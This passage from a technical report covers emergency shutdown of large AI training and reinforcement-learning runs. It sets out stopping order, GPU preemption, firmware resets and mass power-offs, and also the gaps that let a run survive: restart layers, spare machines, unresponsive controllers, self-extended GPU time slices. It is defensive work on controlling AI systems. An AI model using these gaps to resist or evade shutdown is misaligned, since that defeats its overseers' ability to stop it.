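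The operator should therefore disable resubmission first, then stop the wrapper, and then kill the processes. In the opposite order, each layer still running can restart whatever the operator has just killed.

The schedulers have their own restart rules. By default, Slurm may put a job back in the queue after a server fails or a higher-priority job displaces it. An ordinary cancellation does not trigger this rule, but switching off some of the servers might, because it would register as a hardware failure. Kubernetes by default restarts a container whenever it ends, even without an error. The first restart is immediate, and later ones follow after delays of 10, 20 and 40 seconds, doubling up to a limit of 5 minutes. A setting for batch jobs can switch off these restarts.

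Deleting a Kubernetes pod prevents such restarts inside that pod, but larger jobs have a controller that manages their pods and replaces any that go missing. Some controllers stop counting a pod as soon as its shutdown begins, so the replacement can start before the old pod has stopped. The operator has to delete the controller's entry, or set the number of pods it maintains to zero, before deleting the pods.

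Stopping a run may also require stopping its spare machines. Alibaba keeps 6% of the GPUs in each segment of its cluster as backups, and Llama 3 used 16,000 GPUs in a cluster of 24,000. Most spares sit idle until needed, but in Lao and colleagues' design, a standby machine warms up by running complete training iterations in isolation, with recorded data in place of real communication. A cancellation that covers only the active servers would miss this machine, which is computing for the run even though it contributes nothing yet.

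Some systems continue at lower speed after losing machines, without restarting. Lao and colleagues tested two of them, Oobleck and Parcae, on 32 GPUs. After losing a machine, Oobleck took 57 seconds to rearrange the model among the rest, and Parcae took 21. Meta's replicas do something similar on nearly 100,000 GPUs in about three minutes. Killing one server only briefly pauses a run of this kind, so an operator has to stop every part of it.

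### Runs at more than one site

Stopping one site stalls a fully synchronous run, but a run made of complete replicas continues at the other site. The sites can also train separately for many steps and merge their weights only occasionally. If they merge every 500 steps and each step takes 20 seconds, a site that loses its partner just after a merge can train for 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes, before it needs to exchange weights with the other.

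Lao and colleagues leave asynchronous training out of their design because they know of no such system in production at scale. Loosely coupled training across distant sites may therefore be rare among the largest runs today. Companies have a reason to adopt it, because slow links between sites matter less when the sites seldom communicate. Infrequent communication also makes the run harder to stop by cutting a link.

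An operator of a run at two sites should cancel it at both simultaneously. Each site normally has its own scheduler and may hold a full copy of the weights, so stopping them one after the other gives recovery software at the second site time to react. Slurm can send a cancellation to several named clusters from one place, but according to SchedMD this normally works only while a central accounting database is running. Slurm can also link clusters into a federation, where one job may have copies at several clusters. One cancellation option removes the copy at a single cluster, and an operator who picks it in a hurry could believe that the whole job has been cancelled. Each site should also have a person or an automatic system that can stop the local part even if the link to the other site is down.

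### The order for a reinforcement-learning run

The manuals for Slurm and Kubernetes set no order for stopping the trainer, rollout engine and sandboxes of a reinforcement-learning run. The following order comes from what each part can do while the others are still running:

1. Cut the sandboxes' outside connections. Leave the internal control network up, because the remaining commands have to travel over it.
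2. Disable everything that starts new work, from the outermost layer inwards: resubmission scripts, retry wrappers, controllers that replace pods, and the service that refills the rollout queue.
3. Kill the rollout engine and its workers with no grace period. From then on the model issues no new commands.
4. Kill the sandboxes, along with any processes that agents left running in them. Keep their disks if investigators will need them.
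5. Let the trainer save a checkpoint, then end it. If the agents may have reached the trainer or the scheduler, skip the checkpoint and end the trainer together with the rollout engine.
6. Release the spare machines and cancel any related jobs still in the queue.

The first two steps matter most. After them, an operator can send the other commands at nearly the same time with little risk. The operator stops the trainer late because it poses the least immediate danger and because, in designs like *Sandman*, killing it first would leave the sandboxes open.

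Killing the rollout engine cuts off the trainer's supply of episodes. A trainer that works through a queue will continue until the queue is empty, then wait. If it waits in the middle of a step, it may never reach its normal save point. The operator should therefore explicitly request a checkpoint, with a deadline, rather than rely on the trainer to stop by itself.

Kubernetes does not guarantee this order unless engineers configure it. When a pod shuts down, its containers normally receive the termination request at different times and in an arbitrary order. If one container runs the agent and another runs the filter that restricts its network access, the filter might stop first, leaving the agent with either no connection or an unrestricted one, depending on the network setup. Engineers can usually prevent this by running the filter as a sidecar, a helper container that receives its termination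 request only after the main containers have finished. But if the grace period runs out, Kubernetes ends all the remaining containers at once and no longer guarantees the order, so even with a sidecar it is better to cut the connection outside the pod.

### A time budget for 16,000 accelerators

The table covers the job on 2,000 servers in the case where the operator has already disabled recovery. It adds up durations that engineers have measured, each on a different system.

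| Stage | Without a final checkpoint | With a final checkpoint | Where the figure was measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the current step | 0 s | up to 20 s | Meta, about 100,000 GPUs |
| Save the checkpoint | 0 s | 24 s | Argonne, 20-billion-parameter model |
| Stop the processes and clean up | 31 s | 31 s | Cloud provider, 8,192 GPUs |
| Total | 31 s | up to 75 s | |

The 31 seconds should hold fairly well for 16,000 accelerators, because the servers end their processes in parallel and Slurm's default message tree needs three hops for either 1,024 or 2,000 servers. But the figure is an average over jobs that something had already interrupted. An emergency shutdown is complete only when the slowest server has stopped, and Lao and colleagues don't report how much the times varied.

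The checkpoint time is the hardest figure to apply to other training runs. Argonne's system wrote about 10 gigabytes a second. At that speed, a model with 400 billion parameters would need nearly 8 minutes to save a checkpoint of about 4.6 terabytes. Anyone training such a model would presumably buy faster storage, so the checkpoint should take less than 8 minutes, though it could still take more than 24 seconds.

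Saving a checkpoint in the background shortens the pause in training but helps less in a shutdown. On the same 20-billion-parameter model, Foreman measured a pause of only 5.4 seconds when the software copied the checkpoint to ordinary memory and wrote it to disk while training continued. In a shutdown, the processes have to stay alive until the write finishes, because an earlier kill signal leaves the checkpoint incomplete. Foreman advises writing a completion marker last, so that nobody later tries to resume from an incomplete checkpoint.

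The default grace period can be too short to save a checkpoint. Finishing a step and saving can take 44 seconds, but Slurm and Kubernetes both send the kill signal after 30 by default, so an operator who just cancels the job may lose the checkpoint. A longer grace period would solve this, and Slurm accepts values up to 65,533 seconds, or more than 18 hours. However, any process that ignores the termination request could then keep running until the longer period ended. It is safer to request the checkpoint first, wait for a fixed time and then cancel with the short grace period, whether or not the checkpoint is finished.

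The configured limits give a separate sum. Without a checkpoint, allow 10 seconds for the message, 30 for the grace period and 60 for processes that don't respond to the kill signal:

10 + 30 + 60 = 100 seconds

Reserving 60 seconds beforehand for the checkpoint brings the total to 160 seconds. Slurm stops waiting for a stuck server at these time limits, so reaching them doesn't guarantee that the run has halted. One stuck server out of 2,000 cannot continue synchronous training by itself, so the weights will stop changing. But its eight accelerators may still be executing a kernel, and if it hosts a sandbox, an agent's processes may still be running.

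Killing one server and waiting for PyTorch's timeout to stop the rest would take at least 10 minutes, around twenty times as long as an ordinary cancellation. All 16,000 accelerators would stay occupied during those 10 minutes, for a total of about 2,700 accelerator-hours.

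## Whether a chip can be interrupted in the middle of a computation

When an operator kills a training process, the accelerator may be partway through a kernel. A preemptive chip can interrupt the kernel and switch to other work, while a non-preemptive chip has to finish it first. On NVIDIA's GPUs, the wait is usually only milliseconds. It becomes a serious problem for programs that never end by themselves, and possibly for chips that run very long programs as a single unit.

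### Where a computation can stop

A GPU splits each kernel into thread blocks, which run the same code on different parts of the data, and hands the blocks to its compute units as they come free. Gilman and Walls (2021), in *Characterizing Concurrency Mechanisms for NVIDIA GPUs under Deep Learning Workloads*, describe a kernel with 200,704 blocks, of which their graphics card could hold 492 at a time. A chip might therefore stop at any of four points:

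| Stopping point | What the chip finishes first | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Between instructions | Almost nothing | Well under a millisecond |
| Between thread blocks | The blocks already running | Under 0.4 milliseconds |
| Between kernels | The whole kernel | Microseconds to tens of milliseconds |
| Between programs | A compiled program, perhaps a whole training step | Possibly seconds |

The waits for blocks and kernels are from *Hummingbird* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). On an NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPU, the kernels of an 8-billion-parameter language model answering prompts ran for between 5 microseconds and 7.49 milliseconds. Across a wider set of models, the longest kernels took tens of milliseconds. Thread blocks' run times varied much less, and 99.999% of blocks finished within 400 microseconds in both training and inference.

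Most research on preemption is meant to let two jobs share a GPU, so the interrupted job has to be able to continue later. *GPREEMPT*, by Fan, Ren and colleagues, divides earlier methods into those that wait for running work to finish and those that reset it. *PREMA* (2019) lists both among the alternatives to saving a kernel's state. A GPU can drain its compute units by letting the current blocks finish, or flush them and run the same blocks again later.

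An emergency shutdown is an easier problem, because the interrupted kernel doesn't have to resume. Hu and colleagues mention an undocumented driver call that interrupts a kernel on NVIDIA GPUs, but they reject it because the kernel cannot resume and because the call works only on certain chip designs. Only the second drawback matters in an emergency, because the run can resume from its last checkpoint, which doesn't contain half-finished kernels.

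### How an NVIDIA GPU changes from one process to another

According to Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully-fledged GPU Multitasking via Proactive Memory Scheduling*, NVIDIA's GPUs have supported preemption since the Pascal generation, and Intel's Xe GPUs support it too. On an NVIDIA GPU, the switch works like this:

1. Each process has its own context, which holds its memory map and the state of its work on the GPU. The driver assigns the context to a time-slice group and puts the group on a list called the runlist.
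2. The GPU runs one group at a time, going round the list. By default a group gets about 2 milliseconds, or less if it runs out of work.
3. When the slice ends and another group has work waiting, the GPU's command processor sends an interrupt to all the compute units. They halt the kernel and jump to a small program called a handler.
4. The handler copies the state of the computation to the GPU's main memory. This includes the registers, the fast on-chip memory and each thread's place in the program, about 200 kilobytes per compute unit.
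5. The compute units load the next group's saved state and carry on with its kernel.

An H100 has 132 compute units, so the handler saves about 26 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the GPU's memory, and leaves the model's weights in place.

The sources disagree about where the interrupt takes effect. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GCAPS*, write that NVIDIA's GPUs interrupt computing work between thread blocks, while Shen and colleagues describe an immediate halt. An experiment by Gilman and Walls supports the immediate halt, at least on the RTX 3090 they used. They ran two kernels with only one thread block per compute unit, which left no gaps between blocks where a switch could happen, and the GPU still alternated between the two. The difference in delay is under half a millisecond for ordinary kernels, but if a block never ends, another process can get the GPU only if the interrupt can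 take effect partway through a block.

### How long a switch takes

Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed timings in *Berth*. They kept an A100 busy with one process that multiplied large matrices back to back, where each multiplication was a single kernel lasting 61 milliseconds. A second process launched a tiny kernel at random intervals of 20 to 60 milliseconds and recorded how long it took to complete. They repeated the test with NVIDIA's preset slice lengths and with a busy process whose kernels lasted 1 millisecond, with 198 to 351 launches of the tiny kernel for each combination.

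| Kernels of the busy process | Time slice | Median completion of the tiny kernel | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.05 ms | 0.08 ms |
| 61 ms | Default | 0.27 ms | 2.26 ms |
| 61 ms | Medium | 11.0 ms | 33.8 ms |
| 61 ms | Long | 22.9 ms | 42.8 ms |
| 1 ms | Default | 0.69 ms | 1.23 ms |

On a non-preemptive GPU, the tiny kernel would have waited about 30 milliseconds on average, and up to 61. On the default setting, it usually waited about 0.2 milliseconds, the time the switch itself takes. The wait was longest when the busy process had just begun a new time slice, because the tiny kernel then had to wait for that slice to end.

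The slice therefore limits the delay, however long the running kernel is. The tiny kernel typically waited longer behind the short kernels than behind the long ones because a 1-millisecond kernel fits inside a 2-millisecond slice and can finish before the GPU switches. When Khodabandehlou and colleagues shortened the busy process's slice to half a millisecond, 99% of the tiny kernels completed within 0.55 milliseconds, compared with 2.25 before. On a GH200, which contains the newer H100, the same change cut this time from 2.00 to 0.33 milliseconds.

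Older estimates are in the same range. Wang and colleagues cite a 2018 study's figure of 50 to 750 microseconds per switch, and they measured an average of more than 200 microseconds on two of NVIDIA's small Jetson boards. Gilman and Walls had their two alternating kernels continuously record the time, and found an average gap of 145 microseconds between the last entry of one and the first of the other. They attributed half of the gap, 73 microseconds, to saving the first kernel's state, though dividing the amount of data by the memory's speed gave them only 38 microseconds.

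The 73-microsecond figure is a rough guess. Gilman and Walls suspected that their card leaves the contents of registers and on-chip memory in place between time slices, because a second program crashed when the two needed more registers than the chip had. If so, the card must have spent much of the gap on something other than saving state. The 145-microsecond figure is a direct measurement and doesn't depend on how the gap is explained.

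NVIDIA's GPUs interrupt kernels on their own schedule to share time fairly between processes, but NVIDIA provides no ordinary command for interrupting a chosen kernel. Hu and colleagues' statement that users cannot preempt a kernel after submitting it can therefore be true, though it seems to contradict the account above. Within a single process, a high-priority kernel has to wait for the blocks already running.

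### From a switch to a stop

These figures are for a switch between two live processes. They show that the hardware can clear its compute units in well under a millisecond, but they don't measure how long an NVIDIA GPU takes to become free after somebody kills a process in the middle of a kernel. The driver then has to destroy the process's context and release its memory, which may be tens of gigabytes. The 31 seconds that Lao and colleagues measured for stopping jobs on 8,192 GPUs includes this work, but they don't report it separately.

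An interruption also stops a process only briefly. In the A100 test, the GPU interrupted the busy process about 25 times a second, and that process lost only 1.2% of its speed. Each time, the GPU restored the kernel and continued running it. Preemption therefore leads to the halted state only if something also prevents the process from running again.

Queued work can delay a halt more than the kernel that is running. A training program usually submits kernels well before the GPU runs them, and newer software bundles them into graphs that it submits together. When Khodabandehlou and colleagues trained BERT-large, an older language model, its longest kernel lasted 15.3 milliseconds. After they compiled the training program into graphs, each step consisted of two graphs, one of 249 kernels that took 193 milliseconds in total and one of 934 kernels that took 382. The GPU can still interrupt a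 graph at the end of a time slice. But if an operator freezes the process on the server's CPU and leaves its GPU context alone, the GPU will work through everything already in the queue. That might take half a second for this model, and it could take longer for a larger model with longer steps. Killing the process avoids this delay because the driver discards the queue.

*XSched* (2025), a scheduling framework adapted to ten kinds of accelerator, distinguishes three levels of hardware support for pausing a job without killing it. At the lowest level, the software holds back new work and waits for the work it has already submitted to finish. Chips at the next level can deactivate a queue, so that nothing more in it starts. Chips at the highest level can also interrupt the running command, and XSched's documentation pairs that function with another that restores the command afterwards.

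On NVIDIA GPUs, the third level works because the driver can change a time-slice group's turn. *Holistic Heterogeneous Scheduling for Autonomous Applications using Fine-grained, Multi-XPU Abstraction* (2025) describes driver functions that disable and re-enable a group. Khodabandehlou and colleagues note that XSched gets a similar effect by setting the group's time slice to zero. Both methods are quick, and on the Jetson boards Wang and colleagues changed the runlist in at most about a millisecond.

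An operator could use this to freeze a run within milliseconds while deciding whether to kill it, if every server had a program ready to pass on the order. But it would be a poor defence against a hostile process, because on every driver that Khodabandehlou and colleagues checked, a program can change a slice without special permission. They warn that a tenant running its own code could lengthen its own slice. If an agent's code may be running on the GPU, the operator should kill the process instead.

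### Kernels that never end

Some kernels have no fixed end, such as a collective-operation kernel that keeps polling for data from a dead accelerator. Programmers also write persistent kernels, which stay on the chip and take new tasks from a queue. A kernel can also loop forever, either by mistake or intentionally.

*Cooperative Kernels* (Sorensen, Evrard and Donaldson, 2017) shows how a GPU can lock up when it does not swap out running thread blocks. The researchers used a Pascal card to run a kernel in which every block had to wait until all the others had reached the same point. The kernel worked with 56 blocks but hung with 57, because 56 blocks filled the chip and kept polling for the last one, which could not start until one of them exited. The card had hardware for preemption but did not use it to swap blocks within a single kernel.

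Interrupting a waiting kernel is more feasible when the GPU switches between processes. In the Gilman and Walls experiment, the GPU interrupted kernels that were writing timestamps in a loop, without any cooperation from them. A kernel polling a flag runs a similar loop and is still executing instructions, so an interrupt should reach it. But in a large training run each GPU normally serves only one process. Unless another process needs the GPU, it won't switch, and the kernel will poll until someone or a timeout kills the process.

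Sorensen and colleagues proposed that programmers mark points where a kernel can give up one of its blocks if the scheduler needs room. They argued that chip makers would not promise full preemption within kernels, since saving the registers of up to 1,024 threads per block and up to 64 kilobytes of shared memory takes too long. Their method would work well for sharing a GPU between programs written to cooperate, but it would not stop a kernel whose author had left out the marked points. The time needed to save state is also irrelevant when the operator wants to discard the work.

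If the driver has stopped responding, the process can get stuck in the uninterruptible sleep described earlier, and the operator has to reset the chip or the server.

### When processes share a context

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets several processes run kernels on one GPU at the same time by putting them in a single time-slice group, so the GPU no longer switches between them. Disabling the group would freeze all the processes together.

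Khodabandehlou and colleagues measured how often a small image-recognition service answered within 15 milliseconds, both alone and while sharing a GPU with a training job. The service met the deadline for 97.3% of requests when it ran alone and 64.9% when it shared the GPU through ordinary time slices. Under the Multi-Process Service it met the deadline for none, even when it had higher priority, because its blocks had to wait behind the training job's.

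A stop order for the whole GPU avoids this difficulty, since everything in the group has to end anyway. The difficulty arises when an operator wants to stop one process and spare another, for example to stop rollouts that share a GPU with a paying customer's requests. NVIDIA also lets operators divide the GPU in hardware into up to seven instances, so that each process has its own part, but an instance sits idle when its owner has nothing to run. For a developer who expects to need selective stops, it is simpler to keep experimental rollouts and customers' work on different GPUs.

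### TPUs and other accelerators

Google's TPUs are the best-documented exception to preemption. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022), which describes Google's software for running programs on thousands of TPUs, states that TPUs are single-threaded and run only non-preemptible kernels. A TPU kernel can be much larger than a GPU kernel because the software compiles a section of the program into one unit, and engineers often compile a whole training step this way.

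The wait could then be as long as a step. Suppose a TPU run had 20-second steps, like Meta's GPU run, each compiled into a single program. If a stop order arrived at a random moment, the operator would wait 10 seconds on average, and 20 at most, for the program to finish, unless they reset the chips or cut the power. Developers could shorten the wait by splitting each step into several programs, but this would probably slow training somewhat.

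These programs are more predictable than GPU kernels in one respect. Barham and colleagues write that the compiled sections usually have bounded loops and few, if any, conditional branches, so the software can estimate their resource needs in advance. A developer should also be able to estimate the longest wait for a program to finish. That estimate fails if the program has to exchange data with a chip that has stopped. Barham and colleagues warn that TPUs deadlock if programs that communicate with each other enter the queues in inconsistent orders, which is why their software schedules all the chips in a group together. Killing the servers of a TPU run one by one might leave the remaining chips stuck mid-program for a similar reason. It is safer to stop submitting new steps on every server and let the current step finish on all the chips.

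The Pathways paper describes the TPUs of 2022, and Google has introduced several generations since. Later generations may be preemptive, but an operator should assume they are not until Google or an independent test shows otherwise. The limit is not inherent in this type of chip. In 2019, *PREMA* proposed a design for preemptible neural processing units, which are single-threaded like TPUs.

AMD's GPUs can abandon a running kernel. Khodabandehlou and colleagues describe a research system, REEF, that resets kernels on AMD GPUs and runs them again later. This works for kernels that give the same result when repeated, as most inference kernels do. Wang and colleagues report that REEF resets kernels within microseconds. A shutdown would not need to run them again. None of the timings above covers Amazon's Trainium. An operator who depends on Trainium, or on any other chip without published timings,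 can measure the delay by launching a deliberately long program on a test machine, killing its process and timing how long the chip takes to accept new work.

### Whether this is what limits an emergency shutdown

Waiting for kernels to finish would limit the speed of a shutdown if the chips could not stop mid-kernel, the kernels were long, the danger lasted until they finished, and no other stage of the shutdown took longer. None of these conditions holds for an ordinary training run on NVIDIA GPUs.

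The A100 and GH200 tests show that these GPUs can stop in the middle of a kernel. If they had to finish the kernel first, the longest one in those tests, a matrix multiplication chosen to be slow, would have delayed the stop by only 63 milliseconds. Adding chips hardly changes the delay, because 16,000 GPUs finish their kernels in parallel. In the earlier example of a run on 100,000 accelerators, 63 milliseconds would add about 2.5 × 10^18 operations, or five billionths of the total.

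The danger can end before the kernel does. Once the operator has cut the sandboxes' connections, a rollout kernel can still compute the next word of a command, but the command can't be sent anywhere. Cutting the electricity stops the chip even in the middle of a kernel.

The other stages are also far slower. Stopping the processes and cleaning up takes 31 seconds, about 500 times as long as the 63-millisecond kernel. A developer who wants a faster stop would gain more from shortening the default grace period than from buying chips with better preemption.

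The claim is stronger for TPUs. Waiting for a 20-second program to finish would add a lot to a shutdown that otherwise takes half a minute, though little to a response that includes human decisions. The claim is strongest when a program never ends and the chip cannot interrupt it, because the operator can then stop it only by resetting the chip or switching it off.

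## Stopping machines through firmware and management controllers

If the operating system or the accelerator's driver has stopped responding, a kill signal may do nothing. The operator can then try to reset the GPU, or switch off the whole server through its management controller. A reset rarely helps, because it normally works only after the training process has exited. A remote power-off works even when all the software on the server has hung, but powering off thousands of servers can take minutes.

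### Resetting a GPU

A reset clears the state of a GPU's hardware and software without rebooting the server. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage*, it requires root access, and no program may be using the GPU, not even a monitoring tool. A live training process therefore blocks the reset, so resets are mostly useful for cleaning up after a run has stopped. A process stuck in uninterruptible sleep still holds the GPU and also blocks the reset, so the operator has to restart the server instead.

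A100 servers whose GPUs communicate through switch chips have further restrictions. The operator can reset a single GPU only while NVIDIA's Fabric Manager software is running, and must otherwise reset all the connected GPUs and switches together. The H100 and later chips don't have this restriction. A customer who rents a virtual machine cannot reset an A100 from inside it, and can reset an H100 only if the cloud provider allows it. The customer can restart the virtual machine instead.

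Sometimes the driver loses all contact with a GPU. NVIDIA's *XID Errors* (2024), a guide to the driver's numbered error messages, lists this as Xid 79, "GPU has fallen off the bus", and attributes it mostly to hardware faults on the link between the GPU and the rest of the server. The driver can no longer command the GPU to stop, but it also cannot send new kernels, so the GPU should soon run out of work. Dell's *PowerEdge* support notice describes GPUs disappearing from one of its AI servers in this way.

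A lost GPU can also block an orderly shutdown of the server. In the forum thread *4x RTX 3090 "GPU has fallen off the bus"*, a user with four consumer graphics cards reports that two methods of resetting the lost card failed. The normal shutdown command then hung, probably because the driver was waiting for the card. A forced reboot, which skips the usual shutdown steps, worked. Another user, in *Kernel: nvidia-modeset: ERROR*, could not reboot remotely and needed someone to switch the machine off by hand. Most data-centre servers have a management controller for this situation.

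When the normal method works, the driver logs Xid 45 as it removes the killed process's work from the GPU. After a mass cancellation, an operator can search the logs for this message and check the servers that did not record it.

### The firmware inside the GPU

Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a small processor called the GSP (GPU System Processor), which runs firmware and takes over some of the driver's work from the server's main processor. The driver sends it requests and waits for replies. If the GSP hangs, the driver waits until a time limit expires.

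Some of these requests are part of cleaning up after a process. A desktop user's log from February 2026, in *Nvidia fails hard and PC (Manjaro) unresponsive*, shows a request labelled "FREE" that received no reply for 6 seconds. In the log from the owner who could not reboot remotely, the driver waited 45 seconds for each of two requests. Two such waits in a row would exceed the 60 seconds that Slurm allows after a kill signal. The logs show how a GSP fault can delay a stop, but both come from consumer hardware, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in a data centre.

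*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on data centres. It covers 855 days of logs, up to May 2024, from 1,168 A40, A100 and H100 GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The GSP was the most fault-prone part of the GPU hardware. More than 99% of its errors left the GPU in an error state and made the user's job fail, and the server had to be rebooted to recover. The H100s were new and lightly used, so the results mainly apply to the A40s and A100s.

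One recovery took 23 hours, including the time to drain the server, when its other jobs could finish. In an emergency, nobody would wait for those jobs.

A GSP fault usually ends training on the affected GPU. The risk in an emergency is that a killed process may linger while the driver waits, and that the server's CPUs can keep running an agent's sandbox. NVIDIA recommends a GPU reset or a power cycle of the server if the error persists. Tencent Cloud attributes one type of GSP timeout to a firmware bug that the driver triggers, and first recommends disabling the GSP.

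Newer drivers also log Xid 154, which shows the recovery action a faulty GPU needs. *Xid 62 / Xid 154 GSP PMU halt crash*, a user's March 2026 report of a firmware crash on a Blackwell workstation card, includes the entry "GPU Reset Required". A shutdown script could use this message to separate the servers that need only a reset from those it should switch off.

### Switching off a server from outside

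The management controller has its own firmware and stays on standby power when the rest of the server is off. Operators usually control it through Redfish, an industry standard for sending such commands over a network. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists power operations among the functions available on its DGX B300 servers. A remote power-off has four steps:

1. The management software looks up the controller's network address and password.
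2. It sends the command over the management network. In NVIDIA's GB200 racks, switches at the top of the rack connect this network to the controllers.
3. The controller checks the password and cuts power to the main part of the server.
4. The management software asks the controller whether the server is off.

Redfish offers both a graceful shutdown and a forced power-off. The graceful version relies on the operating system to shut itself down, so it can hang like the graphics-card owner's shutdown command. An emergency stop should use the forced version, which loses unsaved work on that server but doesn't need the operating system, the driver or the GSP.

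The command can still fail at any of the four steps. NVIDIA's *Manual Addition of GB200/GB300 Rack Entries* describes how an administrator registers each controller so that the cluster software can control that server's power. If the entry has the wrong address, the command will go to the wrong machine or to none. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting the NVL72 inference power pilot*, a guide to software that manages power on GB200 and GB300 racks, covers controllers that cannot be reached and others that accept a new power limit but do not apply it. NVIDIA suggests checking the network and the password, then resetting the controller, and excluding the server from power management if that fails. Excluding the server is sensible when the goal is to save electricity, but in an emergency that server would keep running.

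Repair software may use the same controllers to restart broken servers, so the operator has to disable it before the power-off, as with the scheduler's recovery rules.

NVIDIA already recommends automatic power-offs for coolant leaks. In its plan for GB200 and GB300 racks, a leak in a compute tray (one of the servers in the rack) makes the tray's controller start a shutdown timer. If a leak affects the whole rack, the cluster software immediately cuts the output of the power shelves, which supply electricity to the trays. The building's control system then opens the breakers. NVIDIA doesn't state how long any of this takes. The commands would work equally well in an AI emergency, so a developer with these racks may need only a new trigger.

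### From one server to thousands

A central program has to send a separate command to each server, and it usually limits how many it handles at once. If N servers respond and F do not, the total time is roughly

(N × t + F × a × w) / k

where t is the time per successful command, a the number of attempts, w the wait before each attempt fails, and k the number of servers handled at once.

Manufacturers publish little about the speed of mass power-offs, so the following example borrows settings from NVIDIA's power-management software. By default, its health check handles 16 servers at a time, and a single request can wait up to 30 seconds. Suppose that each successful command takes 1 second and that the program tries three times before giving up on a server. For the earlier job on 2,000 servers:

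- If every controller responds, the power-off takes 2,000 / 16 = 125 seconds.
- If 10 controllers do not respond, it takes (1,990 + 10 × 3 × 30) / 16, or about 180 seconds, and 10 servers are still on at the end.

Stopping the 12,500 servers of a 100,000-accelerator cluster would take 13 minutes even if every controller responded. Handling 200 servers at a time would cut this to about a minute. But three failed attempts at 30 seconds each still take 90 seconds, so a few unresponsive controllers would then determine the total time. It is better to make one short attempt and, if the controller doesn't respond, send somebody to cut the power to its rack.

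The figure of ten unresponsive controllers out of 2,000 is an assumption. Cui and colleagues found that Delta's GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, which would mean about 10 out of 2,000 were out of service at any moment. But a server can be out of service while its controller works normally, so the two rates may differ a lot.

Other software can also delay a shutdown. NVIDIA's *Inference power pilot* recommends no more than four simultaneous connections to each controller on GB200 and GB300 systems, and the power-management software uses two of them. If monitoring tools occupy the rest, the power-off command may have to wait. The same guide includes a health check that tests every controller and can take up to an hour on a large cluster. Operators should run it regularly, since it would be far too slow to run during an emergency.

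The order in which servers are powered off also matters, because rollouts and sandboxes continue until the power-off command reaches their own servers, even if training has already stalled. Suppose the 1,000 rollouts from the earlier example depend on 100 of the 2,000 servers. If those 100 are spread randomly through the queue, the rollouts last about 63 seconds on average and issue some 6,300 commands. If the operator puts those servers first, the rollouts last about 3 seconds on average and issue roughly 300 commands.

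Switching off whole racks instead of individual trays reduces the number of commands. A GB200 rack of this type holds 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays, so 16,000 GPUs fill about 223 racks with some 4,000 trays. Each rack has eight power shelves, and half of them can carry the full load if the others fail, so the operator has to switch off all eight to be sure. That still takes nearly 1,800 commands. Using a breaker for the whole rack or row takes far fewer.

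### Power limits and the power brake

Most published timings for management controllers are for reducing a GPU's power. The best-known come from Microsoft's *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether a cloud provider could install more servers than its power supply can run at full load. The provider would need to reduce consumption quickly when too many servers were busy at once. At the worst overload the paper considered, 133%, the backup power system could handle the load for only 10 seconds.

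Cloud customers often control the GPU's driver, so the provider has to use the management controllers. For a row of 40 DGX A100 servers, Patel and colleagues assumed that out-of-band limits on power or clock speed take 40 seconds to take effect. The power brake takes 5 seconds. Detecting the overload adds 3 to 5 seconds, so the brake just meets the deadline, while the power and clock limits miss it by half a minute. The researchers repeated these figures in a 2024 talk, *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, where the 5 seconds covers all the servers.

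These timings are for one type of server from 2020, and Patel and colleagues don't give a range or the slowest case. Newer figures are much lower, but none is for a whole rack.

| Action | Hardware | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-band limit takes effect | A100 servers, 2023 study | About 40 s | Setting in a simulation |
| Power brake takes effect | A100 servers, 2023 study | About 5 s | Setting in a simulation |
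| Controller reads or writes a power limit | GB200 and GB300 racks, 2026 | 99% within 0.8 s | NVIDIA's target |
| GPUs respond to a signal to change power | Three V100s, 2026 study | About 0.1 s | Measurement |

NVIDIA's target applies to each controller, and real controllers may miss it. By default, the software times out an operation after 1.5 seconds, so its statistics leave out slower replies. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide explains what to do if replies take about 30 seconds. *GridPilot* (2026), a paper on computing clusters that adjust their power consumption to help the electricity grid, reports the V100 measurement, which required a special fast control path. With ordinary Python software, the slowest 1% of responses took more than 250 milliseconds. The V100 dates from 2017, and the study's figures for large installations are projections.

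The greater problem for an emergency shutdown is that all four actions leave the GPU running. The power brake lowers an A100's clock to 288 megahertz, about a fifth of its normal 1.4-gigahertz maximum, so the chip still executes hundreds of millions of cycles a second. Patel and colleagues describe this slowdown as almost a halt that stops all progress, which may be true for a customer waiting for an answer. If training slowed in proportion to the clock, a 20-second step would take about 100 seconds and the weights would keep changing. If agents slowed by the same factor, 1,000 rollouts would still issue about 72,000 commands an hour.

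A power cap slows training even less. In Microsoft's tests, a lower clock limit reduced the peak power of two training jobs by 22% and their speed by only 10%. Some developers cap their chips all the time. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster of about 83,000 GB200 GPUs that run at 960 watts, 80% of their rated maximum. The cap lets more chips fit within the same power budget, and the whole cluster does about 11% more work than it would with each chip at full power. A regulator's order to cap these GPUs at 80% would therefore have no effect.

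The brake could still be a first step on servers that host rollouts, since it takes effect within seconds and reduces the number of commands while the slower power-off proceeds. Cutting the sandboxes' outside connections is better than braking the servers that host rollouts, if the operator can do it just as fast. Braking the trainer's servers delays a final checkpoint, because the trainer has to finish its step at the lower speed, so an operator who wants to save the trainer's work should leave those servers unbraked.

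### Whether a firmware path is safer

The argument for relying on firmware is that the training job cannot touch the management controller, so an agent that takes over the operating system should not be able to block a power-off, even if it can block a kill signal. But firmware is also software, so it can hang, and attackers can exploit it.

The objection about hanging is much stronger for the GSP than for the management controller. The driver depends on the GSP, so a GSP failure can prevent a stop that would otherwise have worked. The management controller is an additional way to stop a server, so if it hangs, the operator can still cancel the job through the scheduler. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 servers do not respond to the kill signal and 10 controllers do not respond to the power-off command. If these failures are unrelated, the expected number of servers on which both methods fail is 10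 × 10 / 2,000, or 0.05. Proposed firmware licences, which would stop a chip that lacks a valid permission, would also add parts that can fail.

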